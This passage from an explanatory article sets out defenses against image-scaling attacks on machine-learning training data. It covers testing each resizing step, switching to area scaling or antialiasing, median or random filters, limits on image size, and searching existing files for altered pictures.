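If the originals still exist, the team can shrink them with area scaling and compare the results with the supplier's copies. A wolf in one version and a sheep in the other would expose the alteration. In old web datasets, however, many originals will have changed or disappeared, so a mismatch could also have an innocent cause.

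### Which measures to take first

A team should first find every place where its pipeline resizes pictures, including the download tool, and test each one. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* demonstrates a simple test that turns one pixel white in an otherwise black picture, shrinks the picture, and repeats this for every other pixel. When TensorFlow shrank a 100-by-100 picture to 5 by 5 without antialiasing, only four pixels affected the new pixel under study, each supplying a quarter of its value. With antialiasing, many more pixels contributed, each much less. The test takes an engineer a few hours and has to be repeated after library updates.

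The next step is to switch to area scaling or turn antialiasing on. For a model not yet trained, the main drawback is slower resizing. For a model already in use, the team should measure accuracy before and after the change, since a loss of a couple of points may justify retraining. If the resizing method can't be changed, the median filter is the better substitute for most training work, because it preserves accuracy and the delay is usually acceptable during training. The random filter suits systems that need speed and can accept worse pictures, and it was more resistant to small adversarial changes.

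Limiting the size of incoming images is easy, but it either discards data or forces someone to shrink the images earlier, which only moves the problem to that step. It works best as an extra precaution where large images are rare.

Searching the existing files comes after the switch, because the search is less urgent once new training runs are protected. It takes computing time, and someone has to check the false alarms. If the search finds altered pictures that were resized with a weak method and used to train an earlier model, the team faces the most expensive measure, retraining that model without them.
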